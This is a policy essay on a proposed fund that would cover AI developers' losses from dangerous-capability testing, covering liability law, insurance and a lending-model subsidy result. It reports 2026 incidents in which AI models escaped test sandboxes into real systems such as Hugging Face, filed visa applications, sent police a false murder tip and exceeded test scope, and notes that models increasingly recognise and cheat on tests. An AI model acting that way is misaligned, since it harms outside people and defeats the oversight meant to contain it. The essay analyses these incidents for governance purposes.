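# A Subsidised Safe-Harbour Fund for Dangerous-Capability Testing: Whether It Would Work and How to Design It

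## Dangerous-capability tests and the protection proposed for them

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests, and let some outsiders run them, before deciding how widely to release a model and with what safeguards. The public has a strong interest in the results, but the developer bears much of the risk of testing. A test can go wrong and harm a third party, and an alarming result can later be raised in court or reported in the press. One proposed remedy is a fund of limited size that would temporarily cover such losses, so that developers run tests they would otherwise refuse.

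### The tests, and who runs them

In a typical cybersecurity test, an evaluator gives the model a target, such as a simulated company network, and a goal, such as copying a particular file, then records how far the model gets on its own. These tests become more expensive, and sometimes riskier, as models improve. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular benchmark, which requires models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy knowledge of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One AI company dismissed the concern, saying its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money but shift the risk to the software's owners.

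Biology tests mostly use stand-ins for the dangerous work. In one common design, novices with access to the model and novices with only a search engine attempt the same harmless task, which resembles a step in making a weapon, and testers compare how well the two groups do. The results can be hard to interpret. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies did so even though the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous.

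Developers do much of this testing themselves or pay contractors to do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes both from third-party evaluators, who need the developer's permission and access to the model. Government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test models. In the United States, the National Security Agency and a centre in the Commerce Department test models before release under a voluntary scheme that began in June 2026, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

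Outside testing therefore depends largely on the developer's consent. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, and attributed short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An audit is broader than a dangerous-capability test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as checking a developer's safety and security claims and judging its systems and practices against standards. An auditor could do all of that without running the specific test the developer fears.

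A developer can test a model during training, before its own staff start using it, or before public release. Most testing happens shortly before public release, which METR considers too late because the risk begins during development and internal use (*The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, also expects a capable model with bad aims to do harm as early as training or internal testing. An early test does not threaten a launch date, but it runs a model that the developer has not finished training to behave well.

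### What a developer can lose

Testing a model's hacking ability requires it to actually try to hack, and if the barriers around it fail, it can harm outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. That same year, an Anthropic model asked to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The developer may have to pay for such damage, but it is hard to predict when. Few precedents settle who owes damages for an AI agent's actions or how careful its developer must be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

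Four legal terms come up often here. A negligence claim succeeds if the developer failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation to punish serious misconduct, such as ignoring a known danger. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, including those it would prefer to keep private.

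A test result can add to a developer's legal liability because plaintiffs can obtain it in discovery. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives novices real help with a pathogen, adds a filter, and releases the model. Someone gets round the filter, people fall ill, and their lawyers obtain the test report. They can use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger, which makes it easier to argue that the filter fell short of reasonable care. If the jury decides that the developer knowingly disregarded the danger, it may also award punitive damages. A developer that had never run the test would have no such report to hand over.

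*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, reports that firms suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Researchers have seen this in cyber insurance, and the study finds no reason to expect AI to be different. This evidence concerns inquiries after an accident in a related field, so it does not establish that any AI developer has refused to run a test for fear that the results would have to be disclosed in a lawsuit. Refusing to test also carries legal risk, since a court may decide that any careful developer would have tested.

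How much the evidence hurts the developer also depends on the liability rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. Under such a rule, the damning report would add little to a claim for compensation, because the developer would owe the money whether or not it knew of the danger. Developers would also have more reason to test, since testing could help them avoid harm they would certainly have to pay for. The report could still expose them to punitive damages.

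Another bill before Congress, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). This would presumably increase the liability from a hacking test that escapes containment. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Liability rules may therefore change after a fund is designed.

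Damage to reputation is harder to put a figure on, partly because no court or invoice sets the amount. Eastland reports that after Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions, the White House's AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification or inadequate corrective action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. Customers and investors read the same news. But a developer may gain trust by being open about a bad result, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

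Finally, a test can delay or restrict a release, as happened with the biology safeguards of 2025. For a company with a rival a few weeks behind, this could easily be the largest loss from testing. It is also the loss with the weakest case for compensation. Holding back a dangerous model is the reason for testing it, and a fund that made up the lost sales would be paying a company not to sell something it should not sell. But a developer that expects a bad result to stop a launch has a strong reason not to test, and a fund that ignores this may not change any developer's decision.

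A test can harm outsiders whatever it finds, and better containment reduces that harm. But containment does not reduce the harmful consequences of a bad result that the developer obtained safely.

### Indemnity, insurance, privilege and safe harbour

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone's losses or legal liabilities. A government or a business partner can give one, with or without charging a fee. The injured person can still sue and collect, but the money comes from whoever gave the indemnity.

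Insurance is an indemnity sold for a premium. The insurer has to set premiums high enough to cover claims across many customers, so it has a reason to find out how risky each customer is. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of American car insurers, who pay when cars crash and therefore fund an institute that rates cars on crash prevention. For untried tests, however, the insurer has no record of losses from which to work out a premium.

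It is unclear how much insurance developers can buy today. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI risks seen so far. But *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies by January 2026. By September, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) was describing a general withdrawal. A developer's current policy might pay for a testing accident, but it would be unwise to assume that its next one will.

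Privilege is a rule that keeps certain documents or results from being used as evidence in court. It commonly covers a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer, which helps explain why, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes, insurers and policyholders who want to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Privilege costs a fund no money, but it weakens the injured person's case and may also harm other developers if the findings stay confidential.

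A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from penalty or liability if it meets stated conditions. A White House memo of 7 December 2026 is a recent example from cybersecurity. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), federal agencies are to spend 12 months encouraging companies to report threats voluntarily, and to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. The companies must still fix the flaws they report.

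In writing on AI testing, "safe harbour" usually means protection for someone other than the developer. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluators, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the term in that sense. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours for good-faith researchers and auditors, provided that auditors follow established best practices and no gap in liability opens up. Such a gap is a greater concern when the protected party is the company that built the model. Indemnity and insurance change who pays the victim's claim but leave the claim intact. Privilege can take away the victim's evidence, and a safe harbour can remove the claim itself, so the victim may receive nothing.

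### The proposed fund

Under the proposal, a fund with a fixed limit, financed by public or industry money, agrees with a developer on certain tests and the precautions for running them. If a test causes a loss of an agreed kind, the fund pays for it. The cover ends once the developer has learned from testing how large the risk is. The payment is an indemnity, and the "safe harbour" in the name refers to the conditions a developer must meet to receive it. The reasoning adapts a result about subsidies from an economic model of lending.

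In a hypothetical example, a developer will do nothing that carries more than a 1% chance of losing over $100 million. Its experts disagree about a certain hacking test: some put the chance of such a loss at 0.1%, others at 5%. The developer gives the two views equal weight, estimates the chance at 2.55%, and refuses to run the test. It therefore never learns which experts were right, and next year it refuses again. This is a no-testing equilibrium, a stable situation in which fear of a loss keeps developers from running the tests that would show how large the loss is.

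Now the fund offers to pay whatever a test costs above $100 million, so the developer can go ahead without breaking its own rule. After each test without an accident, the pessimists look a little less likely to be right, and after 30 of them (assuming the tests are alike and independent) the estimate drops just below 1%. The developer then no longer needs the cover and can carry on alone. If accidents happen instead, it has learned that it must contain the test better or give it up, and the reason for the cover has also gone.

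Telling a one-in-twenty risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk takes thirty tests, which is a lot, and rarer disasters would take far longer to learn about. Lawsuits are also slow, so a month without one after a test is little evidence about whether the results will end up in court.

As of early December 2026, no government or industry body appears to have set up or formally proposed such a fund for AI. The closest proposal is perhaps the mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures, in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026). Frontier developers would put their own money at stake, and the mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a larger structure that combines compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance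 (insurance for the insurers) behind both for rare catastrophes. Both schemes are designed around harm from AI systems in general. Neither is meant to get a developer to run a test it would otherwise refuse, or to close once the risk is known.

Other proposals offer legal protection without a fund. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers who opt into private certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse. California's SB 813, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), takes a similar approach. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI supported an Illinois bill in April 2026, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or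 recklessly and had published its safety reports. These proposals would reward developers for meeting a standard or publishing a report, but would not pay for a test that went wrong.

A fund that used federal money would also meet political resistance. In September 2026, Bessent said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Supporters could fairly reply that paying victims does not absolve anyone. But Bessent also objected to the government taking over a responsibility that belongs to the companies. That objection applies to a fund paid for by taxpayers, and much less to one paid for by the industry.

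AI has no working example of such a fund, but other fields offer precedents for parts of it. Stetler draws on several, including the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the American nuclear industry's liability and backed its private insurance with a federal indemnity. Congress added a shared industry pool in 1975.

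## Finding out which tests are refused, and why

A fund that covers losses from testing can persuade a developer to run a test only if the developer refused for fear of those losses. It won't help if the developer skipped the test because it had no time or expected to learn nothing. The fund's designers therefore need a list of refused tests with the real reason for each. Nobody appears to have published one, but legal scholars have argued that developers have good reason to refuse, and the testing accidents of 2026 give some idea of what developers do after testing has caused them losses.

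### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to AI. A developer sued over an injury can cite its tests as proof that it took care. But the plaintiff can use the same records to prove that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages, and to show that the model is capable of this kind of harm, which helps prove causation. Ramakrishnan proposes a legal duty to investigate, but the same problem could also support the case for a subsidy.

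The point about causation comes from older lawsuits over toxic products. A person who falls ill after exposure to a chemical has to prove that the chemical can cause that illness. This usually takes scientific studies, and the manufacturer is best placed to run them. If it never does, the claim may fail for lack of evidence. Ramakrishnan cites two law review articles from 1997. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* argues that the causation rule rewards companies for staying ignorant, and Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explains why a company might rationally decide not to test. Berger wanted courts to drop the requirement and hold companies liable for failing to investigate the risks.

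The comparison with AI is imperfect. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it, so the developer cannot keep the public from learning what it can do simply by not testing it. The developer has more control over what outsiders learn about a model it uses only internally. How it releases a model also affects whether victims can trace an attack. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what users do, but if people can download the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release.

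Ramakrishnan also thinks the incentive not to test is stronger in AI than in other dangerous industries, where regulators can demand tests and punish concealment. This is a little overstated. The same article notes that recent state laws require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against some catastrophic behaviour. But a developer that writes its own protocol can leave out the test it most wants to avoid.

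Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve the problem only partly at best, by making the developer's knowledge matter less, and suspects it would make things worse. Under strict liability, proof that the model caused the harm is nearly all the plaintiff needs, so the developer has more to lose by producing it. The developer also gets no credit for having been careful, which removes one of its main legal reasons to test.

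*The 6D effect*, by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar legal facts. A company that ignored a written warning is much more likely to lose in court, so a single email from an employee can make it more careful. Casper also reports that companies often avoid putting risks in writing for this reason. Both effects can be real, because a company has a reason to act on a warning that already exists but can also choose not to create a new one in the form of a test report.

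Casper's best example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a fatal fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was unsafe in fairly slow collisions, and a California appeals court relied on those tests when it upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. A nervous developer fears that its own tests will be used against it in the same way. But the court was punishing Ford for selling the car without fixing the tank, so a developer that acts on a bad result is in a much better position.

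In November 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of another of the examples, *Hardwick v. 3M*, because the plaintiff could not trace the chemicals in his blood to the companies he had sued. Casper describes the case as a ruling against a company that had known for decades about the risks of its chemicals, but it now illustrates Wagner's point better than Casper's.

Refusing to test also carries legal risks. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, the complaint accuses OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan cites several other suits with similar accusations against OpenAI, which is using its tests as a defence. A company lawyer can therefore argue to management that following the industry's best practice on testing is in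 the company's own interest.

Still, a plaintiff can more easily fault a developer for cutting its whole testing programme short than for skipping one test that few outsiders have heard of. The plaintiff has to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury, for instance because the developer would have held the model back. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that this will be hard to prove because the models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. If Weil is right, a developer runs little legal risk by skipping a test.

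In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. This seems to conflict with the evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress the findings of investigations, but companies could well test more before an accident and write less down after one.

The legal argument for refusing a test is strongest when outsiders would not expect the developer to run it and the developer could not easily act on a bad result. If the developer can fix a problem the test finds, the test and the fix together make a good defence.

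### What the accidents of 2026 did to testing

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation material into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, eight days after the models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

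OpenAI could have stopped its cyber evaluations earlier, and in late June and early July it was, if anything, too willing to test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July OpenAI dealt with what looked like a smaller security problem and then restarted its cyber evaluations.

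Hugging Face did not sue. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) points out that a smaller company has commercial reasons to cooperate with OpenAI, and that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, as Axios reports, and Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. These demands for records were the first public legal consequences, and no claim for damages had followed.

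OpenAI also chose to take on large costs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of models intended for release, a hold on the company's largest planned training run, and new monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company gives no total but writes of great cost and delay. It acted partly because of the breach and partly because it suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Some evaluations resumed under the new controls, while others were still on hold in late August. A fund that paid outsiders' claims would have covered almost none of these costs.

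The breach led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. The company found that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had believed these tests had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed.

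By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its cyber evaluations, both internally and with outside partners. Under the new rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests have no internet access by default. Before allowing an exception, Anthropic and the evaluator work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Since then, the institute has stopped giving models live internet access by default.

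The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) were milder. Some involved US government websites, and Anthropic judged that they had done minimal harm. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The disclosure also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

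ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, writing on a tip form that it might have information about the case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Police officials then met company representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The episode was plainly embarrassing, but a fund that paid for damage would have had almost nothing to pay.

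This doesn't look much like a no-testing equilibrium. Developers stopped tests after accidents, tightened their precautions, and resumed much of the work within weeks, without anyone offering to cover their losses. The lasting restrictions are on live internet access, and the stated reason is that the models are hard to contain. Developers may have other reasons they would rather not publish. But the AI Security Institute, which has no models to sell or launch, also restricted live access, which suggests the worry about containment is genuine.

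### Other reasons a test does not happen

Developers already run many dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, counting only those in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet. It started cyber evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has added harder ones since.

Developers also publish findings that could hurt them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses whether its models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admits that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. That admission would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, and OpenAI published it two days after Alabama's subpoena. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated independently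 and published a separate report the same day. Perhaps OpenAI reasoned that the records would come out anyway. Even so, this suggests that fear of legal discovery doesn't govern everything a developer does.

Published tests cannot show which tests a developer decided against. Outside evaluators are a better source, but they mostly complain about other problems. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Some evaluators can no longer afford the computing power that larger tests need.

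A test built on 20 unpublished software flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran the model, at the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted. Liability cover would not help with any of this. A grant could pay for computing power and software flaws, but only the developer can give evaluators more time. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and cheating on them, so a developer may honestly conclude that a particular test is not worth running.

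These obstacles can also hide a refusal. A developer that fears a result can give the evaluator only four days and a slow connection instead of refusing the test, and the evaluator will report that it ran short of time.

### Asking about one test at a time

General questions about whether liability discourages testing will get general answers. It is more useful to ask about particular tests, in four steps:

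1. Name the test. "Hacking tests" is too broad, because developers run thousands of them. Specify the model, which safeguards are off, what the model can reach, and what would count as a bad result.
2. Ask who declined it, and on what ground. Engineers may think they cannot contain the model, the finance department may object to the price, and lawyers may not want the result on file.
3. Ask whether money or legal protection would change the answer, and on what terms.
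4. Sort the feared loss into harm to outsiders, evidence in court, damage to reputation, or a delayed release.

Developers' honest reasons for refusing tests will be hard to get in writing, because a memo recording that a developer declined a test for fear of the result would be one of the worst documents it could hand over in a lawsuit. Outside evaluators can name tests they proposed and developers turned down, but those who depend on the developers for access may be reluctant to. Comparing companies also helps, because if one developer runs a test and a rival with similar legal exposure refuses it, legal exposure alone cannot explain the refusal.

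Developers also have a reason to exaggerate their fear of liability, because free cover is worth having even for a test they would have run anyway. The third step should therefore end with the developer agreeing in writing to run the named test by a certain date if it receives cover on stated terms. If it will not sign, it probably had some other reason for refusing the test.

The AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both restricted hacking tests that combine disabled safeguards with live internet access, because a model may go beyond its task and harm strangers. In the institute's tests, this happened in about 21% of runs. If runs are independent, ten more at that rate would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such case. Most of these cases might cost very little, but a fund meant for unlikely losses should not cover something so likely.

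Anthropic will consider an exception if it can reliably detect and stop a model that strays. Money for better monitoring or a more realistic closed network would help to meet that condition, but a promise to pay victims would not. Cover becomes relevant if a developer's engineers are satisfied but its lawyers still refuse because of a small remaining chance of a very large claim. No developer appears to have said publicly that it is in that position.

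No developer appears to have publicly refused a laboratory trial of biological assistance for fear of liability, so the fund's designer would have to start by asking developers whether they have refused one, and why. A head of research might object that the trial would take months when the launch is weeks away. A head of safety might say that the company already applies strict safeguards as a precaution, as several did in 2025, so a bad result would change nothing.

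The lawyers might object to the result itself, because if someone later misused the model, a clear finding that it helped novices would prove that the developer had known of the danger. The designer should ask them whether they would approve the trial if no court could see the result, or if someone else would pay any damages. A yes to either would be evidence that protection could get the trial run. But safeguards already in place weaken this objection, since the developer could show that it had acted before it was sure of the danger.

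The two tests differ most in the harm they could do to outsiders:

| Feared loss | Hacking test with live internet access | Laboratory trial of biological assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | High, and the main reason for the restrictions | Low, because the laboratory work is harmless |
| Evidence in court | Logs show what the model did, and after 2026 a developer can hardly call such an accident unforeseeable | Serious if the model clearly helped the novices |
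| Damage to reputation | Possible even when the harm is slight, as with the police tip | Depends mostly on the result and on how the developer responds |
| Delayed release | An accident can halt training and testing for weeks | The trial may outlast the launch schedule, and a bad result may restrict the release |

A fund that paid only for accidents would hardly help the laboratory trial. It could help the live-internet test once developers can contain their models well enough to make accidents rare.

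## The lending model and what its subsidy result proves

The lending model behind the proposed fund comes from *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025), which offers an explanation for why banks turn down minority applicants who are as creditworthy as the people they accept. A bank can overestimate how much one group's repayments vary, refuse to lend because of that estimate, and so never collect the data that would correct it. The paper proves that a temporary subsidy can get the bank out of this trap. The main argument holds under its assumptions, but it establishes much less about the cost of the subsidy than the abstract suggests.

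### How a bank gets stuck

The model has two banks and two groups of borrowers, a majority group W and a minority group B. In each period, a bank decides whether to lend to each group. The profit on a loan is assumed to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with average μW for group W and μB for group B. The two averages are equal and positive, and both banks know this. They may not know σB, the standard deviation of profits from group B, which measures how widely those profits spread around their average. About two-thirds of loans earn a profit within one standard deviation of the average.

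The mainstream bank charges a low interest rate and has a strict rule about losses. If Π is its total profit in a period, the rule is:

P(Π < ρ) ≤ α

Here ρ is the largest loss the bank finds acceptable, written as a negative number, and α is the highest chance it will take of losing more than that, typically 1% or 5%. Banks call this a value-at-risk constraint. The bank will refuse a loan that breaks this rule, however much it expects to earn.

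The bank does not know σB, so it applies the rule using an estimate, σ̂B. If the estimate is too high, the bank refuses a loan that would be profitable and safe enough. It revises the estimate only when it sees how its own loans to group B turn out, so if it makes none, it keeps the same estimate and refuses again in the next period. Theorem 1 states that this can go on forever, while a second bank lends to group B at higher interest rates. Nobody in the model is prejudiced. The mainstream bank is right about the average profit, and its only mistake is overestimating the spread.

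The paper argues, less convincingly, that the expensive bank can lend because higher interest protects it against losses. But in the model as the text describes it, a higher rate increases the profit on good loans and does not reduce the losses on bad ones. So when the expensive bank lends only to group B, as it does in the trap, it exceeds a given loss limit exactly as often as the mainstream bank would. Assuming that the expensive bank accepts larger losses easily fixes this problem. The mainstream bank would be stuck even if it had no competitor.

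*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2026), the published version of the paper, adds data on 431,551 American mortgage applications. Debt figures were missing for 4.0% of Black applicants and 1.3% of white applicants. Among applicants whose income was missing from the file, lenders rejected 57.6% of Black applicants and 23.1% of white applicants. This fits the idea that incomplete records make a group look riskier. But lenders also rejected 26.1% of Black applicants with complete data, compared with 9.8% of white applicants, and missing data cannot explain that gap. The comparison is descriptive and does not show that a loss limit caused any of the rejections.

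### How the subsidy gets it out

The subsidy in each period is the smallest payment that lets the bank lend to both groups without breaking its rule:

s = max{0, ρ − (μW + μB) − Φ⁻¹(α)(σ̂B + σW)}

Φ⁻¹(α) is the number of standard deviations from the average at which only a share α of outcomes are worse. For α = 5%, it is −1.645, so the formula calculates a bad-case profit that the bank expects to fall short of only 5% of the time and compares it with ρ. If the bad-case profit is below ρ, the regulator makes up the difference.

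Suppose that α is 5%, both averages are 1, σW is 1 and ρ is −4. The bank believes that σB is 5, but it is actually 2. The bank expects a total profit of 2, and its bad case is 2 − 1.645 × 6, or −7.87. That is 3.87 below the limit of −4, so the first subsidy is 3.87. The bank would lend without a subsidy only if it believed σB was at most 2.65, so a bank that knew the true figure would already be lending.

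After M loans to group B, the bank revises its estimate of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

σ̂²(M) = [σ̂²(0) + Σ(πm − π̄)²] / (M + 1)

In words, it takes its original estimate (25 here), adds the squared distance of each observed profit πm from their average π̄, and divides by the number of loans plus one. Real profits are random, but the squared distances add up to 4 × (M − 1) on average. With that figure, the estimates and subsidies are:

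| Loans made so far | Estimate of σB | Subsidy for the next loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 3.54 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 0 |

The subsidies come to about 6.6 in all. In an actual run, though, the estimate after five loans would be low enough for the bank to lend unaided only about 63% of the time. A bad loan can also push the estimate back over the limit after the subsidy has stopped.

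Theorem 2 shows that in these random cases, if the true σB is below the limit, then with probability one the bank eventually stops needing a subsidy permanently. The proof uses the law of large numbers, by which the estimate converges to the true value as loans accumulate. Once the subsidy is no longer needed, the expensive bank has to cut its rate to compete, so borrowers in group B get cheaper credit permanently. But the theorem does not give the time when this happens, and nobody could tell that it had happened, because the next few loans might always push the estimate up again.

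Corollary 3 extends the result to any temporary guarantee, G, that keeps the bank within its rule:

P(Π + G < ρ) ≤ α

A regulator can therefore hand over cash or promise to cover part of a loss. The bank will lend in either case and learn the same things from lending.

### Money committed and money spent

The two kinds of help have very different costs. A cash subsidy of 3.87 costs 3.87 even if the loan does well. A guarantee pays out only if the bank's profit falls below −4, and then only enough to bring it back to −4, up to a maximum of 3.87. In both cases the bank ends up below −4 only if its own profit was below −7.87, so both satisfy the rule equally well. Bouyamourn and Tolbert define the subsidy as a payment but then describe the regulator as covering any shortfall up to that amount, and they don't mention the difference.

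In the example, the true standard deviation of the bank's total profit is 3, if one adds the two groups' figures as the paper does. Profit would fall below −4, which is two standard deviations below the average of 2, about 2.3% of the time. Even if every shortfall used up the whole 3.87, the first guarantee would cost less than 0.09 on average. Most shortfalls would be much smaller, so the expected cost is nearer 0.025. All five guarantees together would cost about 0.07, compared with 6.6 for the cash.

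The bank estimates a 16% chance of a shortfall, so it values the first guarantee at about 0.37. The regulator can provide the guarantee for a fifteenth of that because the bank overestimates the risk. If the bank were right, the guarantee would cost the regulator an average of 0.37 per loan.

A regulator still has to be able to pay the full 3.87 if the first loan goes badly. If it pays nothing on that loan, it can use the same money to back the second guarantee, so it doesn't need to set aside 6.6 at the start. But it could end up needing more than 6.6 in total, because when loans go badly, the regulator pays out and the bank's estimate of σB tends to rise, which makes the next guarantee larger.

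The published version cites an existing partial guarantee, the US Federal Housing Administration's mortgage insurance, which covers lenders when borrowers default. Bouyamourn and Tolbert suggest that such programmes could do more good if they covered extreme losses for a limited learning period.

The guarantee is so cheap partly because the bank follows a value-at-risk rule, which limits how often it loses more than 4 but not how much more it loses. The published version also considers a stricter rule, expected shortfall, which is based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Under this rule, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.063, and the first cash subsidy in the example rises from 3.87 to about 6.4. A capped guarantee that only brings the bank back up to −4 could never satisfy the stricter rule, because the very worst outcomes would still be below −4 and nothing else in the worst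 5% would be above −4 to offset them. The regulator would have to top the bank up to a higher figure, so the guarantee would pay out more often.

### Finite does not mean small

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that a "small, finite subsidy" is enough. Theorem 2 proves that the required subsidy is finite, but nothing in the proof limits its size. The published abstract no longer calls the subsidy small, though the list of contributions still calls it "modest".

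The 2025 arithmetic overstates the subsidy because it adds the two standard deviations together, which is right only if profits from the two groups are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, a good loan to one group often offsets a bad loan to the other, and the standard deviation of the total is √(σW² + σ̂B²). With the bank's mistaken estimate, that is 5.1 instead of 6. The first subsidy drops to about 2.4, and the bank would lend without a subsidy if it believed σB was no more than about 3.5. The published version makes this correction. Profits on real loans are probably partly correlated, because a recession hurts both groups.

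The updating rule has a more serious problem, which makes the subsidy look too short. It gives the bank's prior beliefs the weight of a single observation. After one loan, the average observed profit is the profit on that loan, so the squared distance between them is zero and the estimated variance falls from 25 to 12.5. This happens whatever the profit is, so even if the loan lost 50, the bank would conclude that group B was half as variable as it had thought.

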